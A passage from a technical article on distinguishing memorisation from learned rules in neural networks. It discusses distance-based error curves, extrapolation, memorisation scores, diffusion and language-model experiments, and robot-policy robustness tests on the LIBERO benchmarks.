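This argument assumes that environments a short distance apart have similar answers, which is often false for edit distance in a room with walls. Opening one cell of the wall in the earlier example shortened a route from 27 steps to 17, so L is at least 10 steps per cell and the bound is almost useless. Adding a dozen separate blocks, an edit distance twelve times as large, can leave every answer unchanged. An error curve for such rooms could look flat or jagged whatever the network had learned, because nearby environments can have very different answers while distant ones have the same answers.

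Biologists have met the same problem. *CaliPPer* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that predict whether immune molecules will bind to a target such as part of a virus. The molecules are chains of amino acids written as strings of letters, and edit distance counts the letters that differ. An earlier benchmark had found no correlation between average edit distance and the models' performance. Zheng and colleagues combined the distances for several chains, including the target's, and gave more weight to chains where a small difference reliably indicates novelty. With this measure, the correlation between distance and performance had a strength of 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight line. For one group of models, the average was 0.87 with the combined measure and 0.43 with the plain edit distance for a single chain.

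A distance measure chosen because it matches the errors will produce a neat curve, so it needs to be checked on cases that were not used to choose it. Zheng and colleagues seem to avoid most of this problem because the weights in their measure depend on how the sequences vary, not on the models' errors. They also tested the relationship on separate data.

A single distance may not predict errors well for every output. In the weather study, distance in temperature and humidity predicted temperature errors well but wind errors poorly. Adding a second distance, based on high-altitude winds, raised the share of variation explained for the east–west wind from 38% to 72%.

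Distance can also trigger an alarm while a network is in use. The lookup table that He and colleagues built for a robot arm raises an alarm when the camera image is too far from every training image. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested such alarms on networks that predict whether the edge of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor will stay stable. When the test plasmas had more extreme shapes than the training ones, a distance alarm separated the two groups only moderately well, scoring 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Many of the new shapes also did little harm to the predictions, since the average error rose only from 0.0083 to 0.0106.

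In a second experiment, the distance alarm went off for all six plasmas from real machines, including three used in training. The rest of the training data contained essentially one geometry, so any other geometry registered as far away.

The opposite mistake, treating a plasma as similar to the training data when it isn't, is more dangerous. For a plasma from DIII-D, an American research reactor, all the summary values, such as size, current and magnetic field, lay inside the training range. But the pressure fell much more steeply towards the edge than in the training data. At one position it was 32% of the central pressure, while 95% of the training plasmas had at least 59% there. A check on the summary values would have missed this. Vakhshouri noticed it because five separately trained copies of the network disagreed.

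The d5* measure is similarly limited because it accounts only for shape. When Lei and colleagues used their network to design wings for flight on Mars, it predicted negative drag for one of them, which is physically impossible. The wings were unusually thin and curved, but the airflow was also very different. Its Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and friction, was 20,000, while the lowest in the training data was about 2.2 million.

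### What networks do far from their training data

The far end of an error curve may depend more on how the network is built than on what it has learned. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's output is made of straight pieces that join where a unit switches on or off. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output of simple ReLU networks becomes a straight line almost immediately outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. They also proved this for an idealised two-layer network of unlimited width.

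Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly between −1 and 1, and beyond x = 1 it continues in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of the curve at that point. At x = 1 + h, it outputs 1 + 2h, while the correct answer is 1 + 2h + h². Its error is therefore h², which is 0.01 at h = 0.1 and 9 at h = 3. The error grows smoothly from zero, and nothing about this growth suggests memorisation.

If the true rule is itself a straight line, these networks can continue it correctly, provided that the training data cover all directions. The count x + y is a rule of this kind, but the shortest path around a wall is not, because it requires choosing the smaller of several totals. A standard method repeatedly updates each place's distance to the goal:

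distance(place) ← min over neighbours of [ distance(neighbour) + length of the step ].

Xu and colleagues compared networks that have this minimum built in with networks that sum the contributions of all neighbours. The first kind only has to learn addition, which is linear, and it worked well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and step lengths. The second kind has to approximate the minimum with its ReLU units. It did much worse outside the training range, though the gap was smaller within it. A steep error curve can therefore mean that the network's design lacks an operation the task needs.

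Networks that take images or text often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that outputs drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input, such as the average training answer. In the networks examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended increasingly on parameters that are the same for every input. Exceptions include images deliberately altered to fool a network.

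The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards so that their values kept growing, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly used blurred, noisy or redrawn pictures, whose values stay in much the same range.

A network whose outputs drift towards the average answer can beat the lookup baseline without having learned the mapping. Suppose a test environment is so far from the training data that its correct answer is unrelated to the stored answer of its nearest neighbour, and both vary around the same average with variance V. The lookup baseline then has an expected squared error of 2V, because both answers vary. A network that always outputs the average has an expected squared error of only V, even though it ignores the environment. Researchers should therefore plot a second baseline that always gives the average training answer, and count only the distances at which the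 network beats both.

### When the answers themselves grow

In a larger environment, the correct answers are often larger, and so are the errors. The far corner of a 10 by 10 room is 18 steps from the door, and that of a 40 by 40 room is 78. A network whose answers are always 5% too high is wrong by 0.9 steps for the first corner and 3.9 for the second. Its error in steps more than quadruples even though its percentage error stays the same.

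Xu and colleagues deal with this by reporting each error as a percentage of the correct answer. Percentages can be inflated near the door, where an error of one step may be 100% of the answer, and are undefined at the door itself, where the correct answer is zero. They can also make harmful errors look small. An agent compares neighbouring cells, whose correct numbers differ by only a step or two, so irregular errors of 3.9 steps could send it the wrong way, even if they are only 5% of the answer.

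Another option is to divide the network's error by a baseline's error at the same distance, which also accounts for some environments being harder for any method. In the weather study, plain interpolation had a typical error of 3.1 degrees, which rose to 5.2 degrees for the most distant January. That month was somewhat harder to predict, but this explains little of the network's error in January, which reached 29.1 degrees.

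## The case for treating memorisation as a matter of degree

People learning English learn a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and memorise exceptions such as "went". Neural networks can also combine rules with memorised cases, as the maze agents trained with random rewards did, so some researchers regard "learned or memorised" as a false choice. On this view, researchers should ask how much of a network's performance depends on having seen particular environments, and which ones.

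Environments have exceptions too. Suppose a robot learns from camera images to drive through open doorways, but one doorway in a training building is blocked by a glass pane that the camera cannot pick up. Nothing else in the image indicates the pane, so the robot can only get that doorway right by memorising it. Its owner would want it to remember the pane and still drive through open doorways everywhere else.

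### The rules-and-facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out when a learner can do both in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, which *Physical Review X* published in November. In their model, each training case is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. Most cases get their label from this rule, but a share ε of them, the "facts", get one by coin toss. The learner does not know which cases are which. It then faces two tests:

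- The *rule error* is the share of new cases on which the learner disagrees with the rule.
- The *recall error* is the share of facts that the learner gets wrong when it sees them again.

A label set by coin toss agrees with the rule half the time. A learner that had learned only the rule would therefore have a rule error of zero and a recall error of 50%. A table of stored labels that guesses on new cases would have a recall error of zero and a rule error of 50%.

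The simplest learner, which has the same form as the rule with one weight per number, cannot do both jobs well. Changing the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, lowers one error but raises the other, and no setting makes both low.

Spare capacity changes this. Farné and colleagues analysed *kernel regression*, which compares a new case with every training case and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. It behaves like an extremely wide network in which only the last layer learns. The similarity function has a linear part, which serves the rule, and a non-linear part, which can store facts. If the non-linear part is not zero and regularisation is close to zero, the learner recalls every fact, however many there are. How well it then knows the rule depends on the balance between the two parts. When training minimises the squared error, the best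 balance is

linear part / non-linear part = 1 / √( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ).

This ratio falls from about 1.03 to 0.83 when the share of cases that are facts rises from 10% to 20%, so a learner with more exceptions to store needs a larger non-linear part.

At the best balance, storing the facts does not raise this learner's rule error. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training cases for each number in the input, it recalls every fact and has a rule error of 20.84%, the lowest it can reach with any balance or regularisation. The minimum for any method is 20.08%. If the linear part is larger than at the best balance, the learner can reach the same rule error only by failing to recall some facts. If the linear part is smaller, the learner recalls every fact but has a higher rule error.

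Once the training set is large, this learner improves more slowly than the best possible method. Quadrupling the data halves its rule error, while the best method would cut the error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate and still recall the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* analyses the related question of when transformers, the design behind most language models, can store a sparse set of facts exactly and still apply the best possible rule.

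Kernel regression is an awkward case for sorting networks into rules and lookup tables. It is built like a lookup table that blends all its entries, but it can learn a rule that works on new cases.

Farné and colleagues also tried the idea on photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave cars random labels. The training set had 6,144 images, 1,228 of them cars. A network with random internal features, in which only the last layer was trained, got many of the cars' labels wrong at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. A four-layer network that had learned its own features still got every car's label right at its best setting. This task was probably easier than the one in the model, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, and a network can store their labels without changing how it separates cats from dogs. In the model, the exceptions look like every other case,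 just as a doorway with an invisible pane looks like any other doorway. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* introduces a task closer to the model's, in which a learner has to infer a general relation between items and also remember an exception to it.

### A memorisation score for each environment

In the rules-and-facts model, researchers know which cases are exceptions because they created them. For ordinary training sets, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a measure that can be estimated for each case:

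memorisation of case i = (chance of a correct answer on i when i is in the training set) − (chance of a correct answer on i when i is left out).

The chances are averages over the random elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters. A score of 1 means networks get the case right only if they trained on it, and 0 means training on it makes no difference.

Calculating this directly would mean retraining without each case in turn. Feldman and Zhang instead estimate a closely related quantity from networks trained on random subsets, which lets every network count towards the score of every case. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 mazes and trains 100 networks, each on a random 500. Any given maze is then in the training set of about 50 networks and missing from the other 50. The results for three of the mazes might look like this:

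| Maze | Solved by networks that trained on it | Solved by the other networks | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0.04 |
| Unusual spiral | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Very hard | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.02 |

The networks memorised the spiral. The very hard maze has a score near zero only because hardly any network solved it, so interpreting the score requires the two success rates as well. With 50 networks on each side, chance typically shifts the ordinary maze's score by about 0.04, so its true value could well be zero.

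Leaving out each maze in turn, with 50 networks per maze, would take 50,000 training runs. Training on subsets takes only 100 runs for all the mazes together, which is still a lot if one run takes a week. The estimate also applies to networks trained on 500 mazes, which probably memorise more than networks trained on all 1,000. Subsets of 900 would be closer to the full set, but only about 10 of the 100 networks would be trained without a given maze, which would make the scores much noisier.

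If the training environments are a random sample from the generator, the average memorisation score is almost exactly the generalisation gap, because an environment left out of training is like any other unseen environment. The individual scores show how that gap is spread across environments. In the experiment with correctly labelled photographs, the gap was about 14 percentage points. The network could have fully memorised one photograph in seven, or gained slightly from having seen each of them. If a few environments account for most of the gap, a researcher can look at what they have in common.

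Feldman and Zhang developed the estimate to test an explanation of why networks memorise. Natural datasets often have a long tail of rare, atypical cases. If the training set contains only one spiral maze, a network has too little data to learn a rule for spirals, but memorising the answer may still help it solve a similar spiral later. Memorising rare cases can therefore raise the score on unseen ones. Researchers can test this by giving the same 100 networks a new spiral maze. If 35 of the 50 networks trained on the first spiral solve the new one, compared with 10 of the other 50, the first spiral has an influence of 0.5 on the second.

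### Networks trained on separate halves

Another test takes less compute because it needs only two networks. Researchers split the training environments at random into two non-overlapping halves, train a network on each half, and give both networks the same new environments. If the outputs depend on stored cases, they should differ, because the networks stored different cases. If the outputs agree, they probably come from something that both halves share.

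The test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so it also works where there is no exact solver. Where correct answers are known, the most informative environments are those that both networks get wrong, since two accurate networks agree anyway. If both networks ignore the wall in the toy room and give the same wrong distances, they have probably learned the same wrong rule.

Some of the best evidence comes from diffusion models that generate images. If two models start from the same random noise and use the same later random draws, any differences between their images must come from the models. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and compared them throughout training. At first, the models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, although they shared no training pictures. As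 training continued, the faces diverged, and each model produced faces more and more like those in its own training set.

To see when memorisation begins, Favero and colleagues trained models with about 500 million parameters on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The time before copying began was roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just as memorisation began, the model produced no copies, and its images were about as good as at any point in training.

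The same network can therefore pass the test at one stage of training and fail it later. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with the network memorising first and generalising later, so the length of training alone is weak evidence of whether a network has memorised or generalised. Once memorisation set in here, the models' error on unseen photographs rose, whereas memorisation did no harm in the rules-and-facts model at its best balance.

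A single model can produce both copies of its training images and new images. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sorted generated images by their distance from the training images and from each other. As the training set grew, the share of memorised images fell gradually and the share of new ones rose. Around this transition, the model also repeatedly generated a small group of images that were not in the training set. A check only for copies of training images would count these as new. Larger networks needed more training images before they stopped memorising.

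When networks trained on separate halves of a dataset produce similar images, much of the agreement could come from simple statistics that any two large halves share, rather than from a shared rule. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes networks trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, the two networks produced images that were more like each other than like the nearest training images. But a linear model, which can use only the average face and how pairs of pixels vary together, also produced nearly identical images for both sets, and these resembled the networks' images.

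Two networks trained on different halves of the environments would also agree almost perfectly if both output the average training answer for every unfamiliar room. Researchers can check for this by training a very simple predictor on each half and testing whether the networks agree on anything that the simple predictors miss.

The same two networks can also agree in some conditions and not in others. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces agreed when they started from heavy noise but diverged when only a little noise was left to remove. They seem to have learned the same broad structure of a face but not the same fine detail. Two networks that predict airflow might likewise agree on the main circulation in a room but differ close to the walls, and a single average over the whole room could hide that difference.

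### Controlled experiments with language models

Memorisation is difficult to measure in most large language models because outsiders don't know exactly what text the models were trained on. For *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models. The eight main ones have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The researchers added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training text for half of these models, and decided at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

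Because the choice was random, the items that never appeared are a fair comparison for the rest. A single training run therefore gives an average version of Feldman and Zhang's measure, but not a score for each item. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller body of text and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models' general abilities did not suffer. With the same number of repetitions, models memorised an item less well when the rest of the training text was larger. They could also forget items that appeared only early in training.

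Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, directly varied the pressure to memorise. They mixed the usual training objective with a sharper one that pushes the model towards near-certainty about its training text, and controlled the mixture with a setting from 0 to 1. They tested six models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. From each set, they added 50 questions and their answers to the training text and held back 950.

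Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and question set, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of the setting. Accuracy on the unseen questions stayed about the same. The average rise was about 21 points for the largest model and 10 for the smallest. Each seen question accounts for two points, so the smallest rises amount to only a question or two, but a rise in all 30 combinations is unlikely to be chance. For the smallest models, the stable accuracy on unseen questions is weaker evidence, because they probably do little better than guessing on many of those questions and their accuracy has little room to fall.

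In these results, the generalisation gap widened as the pressure to memorise increased, although the models were no worse at new questions. A wider gap therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned less of the rule.

### The demand for a verdict

Someone deciding whether to use a network needs a yes-or-no answer, and the amount of memorisation may matter much less to them than whether the network's rule covers the environments where it will be used. A network that has stored half its training mazes can be usable if it also has a sound rule for new ones.

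A network that has memorised none of its training rooms can still fail in new ones. For example, a network that has learned the count x + y has a memorisation score of zero for every square, empty room, because it gives the right answer whether or not the room was in the training set. Two networks that learned this count from separate halves of the training set would also agree in every room. But the count is wrong wherever a wall forces a detour, so neither the memorisation score nor agreement between networks can replace a test on rooms with other shapes and layouts.

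But a verdict applies only to a stated range of environments, and the degree of memorisation can affect what that range should be. Suppose the robot trained in ten buildings and gets 95% of their doorways right. What it has stored about glass panes helps if it will work only in those ten. In an eleventh building of the same kind, the 95% is too optimistic, and the memorisation score helps to estimate by how much. An average score of 0.10 would suggest about 85%. For this estimate, the researcher has to leave whole buildings out of training rather than single doorways, because a network that has seen the other doorways in a corridor has already seen most of what it needs to recognise the missing one.

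## Does failure in a changed environment show memorisation?

A low score in a changed environment may not mean that a network memorised its training environments, though researchers often treat it as proof. In the maze results, a solver that behaved like dead-end filling failed on mazes with loops even though it had not stored any mazes. Robot policies are the most disputed case. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran similar tests on many of the same networks and found similar sharp drops in performance, but explained them differently.

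### The LIBERO benchmark

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the alphabet soup in the basket", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations of a robot performing tasks. The network outputs a short series of movements at a time. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

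LIBERO, published in 2023, is the most widely used benchmark for these models. It has 130 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. Researchers usually report results on 40 of the tasks, divided into four groups, and many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time. But as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are the same in testing as in training, and the objects' starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A robot could therefore often succeed by replaying a demonstration.

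Zhou and colleagues therefore altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved the objects, changed the surroundings, or changed the instruction, either by rewording it or by setting a new task in the same scene. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task, and report that success fell from above 90% to 0.0%.

The table shows scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, averaged over the four groups of tasks. They appear in *RageVLA* by Singh and Kanjilal (2026), together with results for a newer policy, also called RageVLA, trained on demonstrations in which the objects were rearranged at random.

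| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Surroundings changed | 68% | 39% | 53% | 89% |
| Object positions swapped | 0% | 0% | 21% | 60% |
| New task in the same scene | 0% | 0% | 1% | 51% |

Average scores fall to zero only when objects swap places or the task changes. The high scores in the first two rows are weak evidence of understanding, because a robot that replays its training movements can still succeed when everything is in its usual place. An average can also hide complete failure on some tasks. With changed surroundings, OpenVLA scored 98% on one group of tasks and 0% on another.

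Newer policies do much better on the two hardest changes, swapped positions and new tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45.0% over both. A reasoning model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), trained only on LIBERO, reached 57.5% with swapped positions and 57.4% on new tasks. It scored only 73.3% with reworded instructions, well below π0.5, so the policies that perform best on one kind of change are not always the best on another. Singh and Kanjilal also describe ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE succeeds almost every time on both changes, but it also receives depth measurements, and its developers tested it on their own layouts.

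### Results by type of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 10,030 test tasks covering seven kinds of change. The last column below comes from *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026), which varies how many movements π0.5 carries out before it takes new images.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 56.4% | 63.9% |
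| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 81.7% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| Light | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 85.8% |

The best overall score found so far seems to be 87.8%, reported in *ΔWAM* (2026). The paper's policy, which also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded in 96.2% of attempts from new starting poses.

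The same model can appear robust on one test and fail completely on another. π0 scores 68.9% on the changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus and 0% on the swapped positions in LIBERO-PRO. Many of the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus only add objects that the robot should leave alone, which hardly affected π0. Its success rate fell much further when Fei and colleagues moved the target itself.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the ways a real robot can go wrong. It applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven policies, whose average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The table shows the share of its normal success that each policy kept, averaged over the seven policies.

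| What the disturbance affects | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|
| The robot's sense of its own position | 54.0% |
| Camera images | 55.4% |
| Instruction | 56.4% |
| Execution of movements | 60.8% |
| Physical scene | 73.8% |

Covering part of the camera image was the worst single disturbance, which left 32.7%. Delaying the robot's commands left 47.7%, although neither the scene nor the instruction had changed. A good rule for choosing movements can fail when the movements arrive late, so this drop is little evidence of whether the policies had memorised their training scenes.

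### When no policy could pass

Some changes make a test impossible to pass. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a fair test should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification usually meets this condition easily, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone brightens it. Environments for agents can break the condition without anyone noticing. In Irpan and Song's example, a simulated robot receives only the positions and speeds of its joints. If researchers change gravity, the best movement changes, but no single observation indicates the new gravity.

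The toy room can show what goes wrong. Suppose a 10 by 10 room has doors at (0,0) and (9,9). Only the first is open in training and only the second in the test, but the picture given to the network doesn't show which door is open. For cell (3,4), the correct number of steps is 7 in training and 11 in the test. The picture is identical, so the network gives the same answer, a, both times, and its two errors satisfy

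|a − 7| + |a − 11| ≥ 4.

No network can be right in both cases. A network that makes no errors in training will be off by an average of 6.6 steps across the test room, whether it searches for a route or looks up the answers in a table. The test therefore cannot distinguish a learned rule from memorisation.

Marking the open door in the picture would make the test fair, because searching from the marked door gives the right answer in both rooms. Irpan and Song also suggest letting the policy use its earlier observations and actions, since it can often infer a hidden quantity such as gravity from them. But a fair test can still depend on something the network had no need to learn in training, such as the meaning of a mark that was always at (0,0).

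LIBERO-PRO may have broken the condition by accident. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task's file, but the test for new tasks changes only the instruction inside the file. In the usual set-up, the robot therefore receives the old instruction while the software checks for the new goal, so a policy that follows its instruction perfectly scores zero. When an independent tester gave π0.5 the new instruction, its score rose from 4% to 26%. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each policy on the leaderboard had received, so the zeros for new tasks are less reliable than those for swapped positions. The same fault would also give policies the original wording in the rewording test, which may explain some of the high scores there.

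Other tests contain environments that no policy could reliably solve. One LIBERO-PRO test moves the target by set distances, and a shift of 35 cm in one direction puts the target beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In LIBERO-MOR, some instructions are deliberately ambiguous while the goal stays the same, so even an ideal policy may have to guess which object to pick up.

Researchers can check for such problems by giving a person or another program exactly the inputs that the network receives, and leaving out any environment where every attempt fails. ASPIRE's results suggest that most of the position and task tests in LIBERO-PRO can be solved, although ASPIRE is an imperfect check because it receives extra depth measurements.

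### Four other explanations for a collapse

A network's performance can collapse in a fair test even if it hasn't memorised its training environments. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and the failed grasp alone doesn't show which. There are at least four explanations to rule out when performance collapses after the environment changes.

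**The network cannot represent the input.** A policy may lack the information it needs, as some room-predicting networks do when a room doesn't fit their canvas. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had no camera on the robot's wrist. On standard LIBERO, the original scored 97.1% and the version without the wrist camera scored 95.3%. When the outside camera moved, their scores fell to 56.4% and 10.4%. Memorisation is a poor explanation for that difference, since the second version mainly lacked a view that the move didn't change.

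Looking inside the network can help test this explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weights that set how strongly one part of the input draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0, attention did not follow the bottle, so π0 may have failed because it never located the bottle.

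**The network has too little computation or time.** Some maze solvers failed on large mazes only because they needed more repetitions. Most robot policies use a fixed amount of computation per decision, but *LoopVLA* by Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) presents one that repeats a block of layers a variable number of times. Varying the number of repetitions while testing such a policy on moved objects would show whether more computation helps.

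*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from the group behind LIBERO-PRO, tested policies by disturbing the scene or the robot during a task. Taking new images more often did little to help. Across five policies and five such disturbances, average success was 21.6% when the robot finished each series of movements before taking new images, 24.1% when it took them halfway through, and 19.2% when it took them after an eighth of the series. But across the full set of 20 mid-task disturbances, pausing the robot after the disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies, so some failures probably came from acting at the wrong moment. A time limit can also cause failures. LIBERO-MOR stops every attempt after 220 steps, so researchers should check whether the failed attempts would have succeeded with more time.

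**The network has a correct rule that works over a narrower range.** Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by measured distances and compared π0.5 with the smaller version of RageVLA.

| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

A gripper that returned to the old position would miss an object 14 cm away, yet π0.5 succeeded in 59.5% of attempts, so it must have adjusted its movements to the object's position in many of them. A single test at 28 cm would have made it look as though the model had only memorised a location. Testing at several distances, starting with the smallest shift at which a replayed movement would miss, can distinguish a rule that works only over a limited range from replay.

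**The training demonstrations can fit more than one rule.** LIBERO's demonstrations of a task all have nearly the same layout. If the soup is always in the same place, "go to the soup" and "go to this place" fit the demonstrations equally well. A policy that learned the second rule fails when the soup moves, even though it may not have stored any individual demonstrations.

The control is to add training examples in which the two rules give different answers. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* did this with ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, which raised π0.5's success rate on other tasks from 19.8% to 96.3% when obstacles were in its path. With a shifted camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, so missing examples may not fully explain the failures.

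### Behaviour that ignores the change

How a policy fails is often more informative than its score. If it makes the same movements after a change that should alter them, its behaviour probably depends on something that stayed the same. A policy that fails only because the image is unfamiliar would be more likely to move erratically.

Zhou and colleagues give several examples from a task in which the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the can. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the spot where the bottle normally stood. It also made nearly the same movements as usual when the instruction was "xxx" or a random string of letters.

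This is stronger evidence of rote behaviour than a score of zero, but these tests have no clear right answer. In the training demonstrations, the robot never refused a task or waited for a better instruction. When a familiar scene comes with a meaningless instruction, doing the usual task may be its best guess. A cleaner test is to name a different object from the scene in the instruction, because the correct movement then changes and the robot can carry it out.

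Fei and colleagues ran such a test, and success fell almost to zero. In the attempts they examined, the policies still tended to go for the original object. They also found that, on one of the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, and concluded that models tend to ignore the instruction completely.

The LIBERO-MOR results show that conclusion is too strong. When Chen and colleagues added distracting content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success. A policy that completely ignored its instruction would have been unaffected. The instruction evidently influences OpenVLA-OFT's movements, even if it doesn't reliably determine which object the robot picks up.

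The policies don't replay movements blindly either. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black ones, success fell to nearly zero. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared policies that received live images with policies that kept receiving the last image from before a disturbance. Its figures imply that live images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success by 51.5 percentage points when nothing moved, but only from 0.0% to 5.4% when the target moved during the task. These results rule out a recording that plays regardless of what the camera shows, but not a lookup table that finds the stored image most like the current one, since such a table also needs live images.

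Ignoring a change is also weak evidence of memorisation when training gave the network no reason to respond to it. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers heavier, as if they were full, and indicated this in the instruction or the picture. One mug's weight rose from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Most of the six policies lifted the heavier objects much as before, and success rates fell. But LIBERO gives every object the same density, so objects of the same size and shape always weigh the same. Its demonstrations could not have taught a policy to handle a full mug differently from an empty one.

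### Memorisation, fragility or shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models relied on "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". Singh and Kanjilal largely agree and describe the older policies as replaying trajectories. Fei and colleagues mostly describe fragility and a bias towards familiar positions, though they also think some models execute memorised movements. Chen and colleagues report where each policy fails without attributing the failures to memorisation.

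*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a later paper from the LIBERO-PRO group, is more cautious. It describes the same behaviour, including grasping at removed objects, but says that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization as the underlying failure mechanism".

Zhang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They tested six policies on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, rather than whether the attempt succeeded. After the requested object and another object had swapped places, five of the policies almost always closed the gripper at the old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

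That result has two possible explanations, because the old location is linked both to the scene and to the object's name. To distinguish them, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to their usual location in that scene. Zhang and colleagues call this a *scene shortcut*. π0 and a variant of it went to where the requested object had been in the training task for that object, even though it was now somewhere else, and π0.5 did so in most attempts. This is an *instruction shortcut*, in which the policy uses an object's name to retrieve a location.

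An instruction shortcut resembles a lookup table keyed by object name. But π0.5 had also learned to find the object in the image, as Zhang and colleagues showed by blocking connections inside the network. The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly or through the image. When they excluded reaches that a shortcut could explain, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The image route seems to carry a rule for locating objects, and the direct route pulls the arm back to the old location.

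They then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the policy was running. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. π0.5 therefore failed some of these tests even though it already contained a rule that could have produced the right movement.

It is also unclear whether π0.5 needed the stored locations to succeed in training scenes. With the direct route blocked, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Retraining the policy without one task and then testing it on that task in its original scene would settle this. If the retrained policy succeeded, it could not have memorised the task, even if it failed when someone moved the object.

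## Does success show that the intended mapping was learned?

A high score does not prove that a network learned the rule its developers intended. Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. In other cases, a different rule gives the right answer in every environment tested.

### A network with a planner inside

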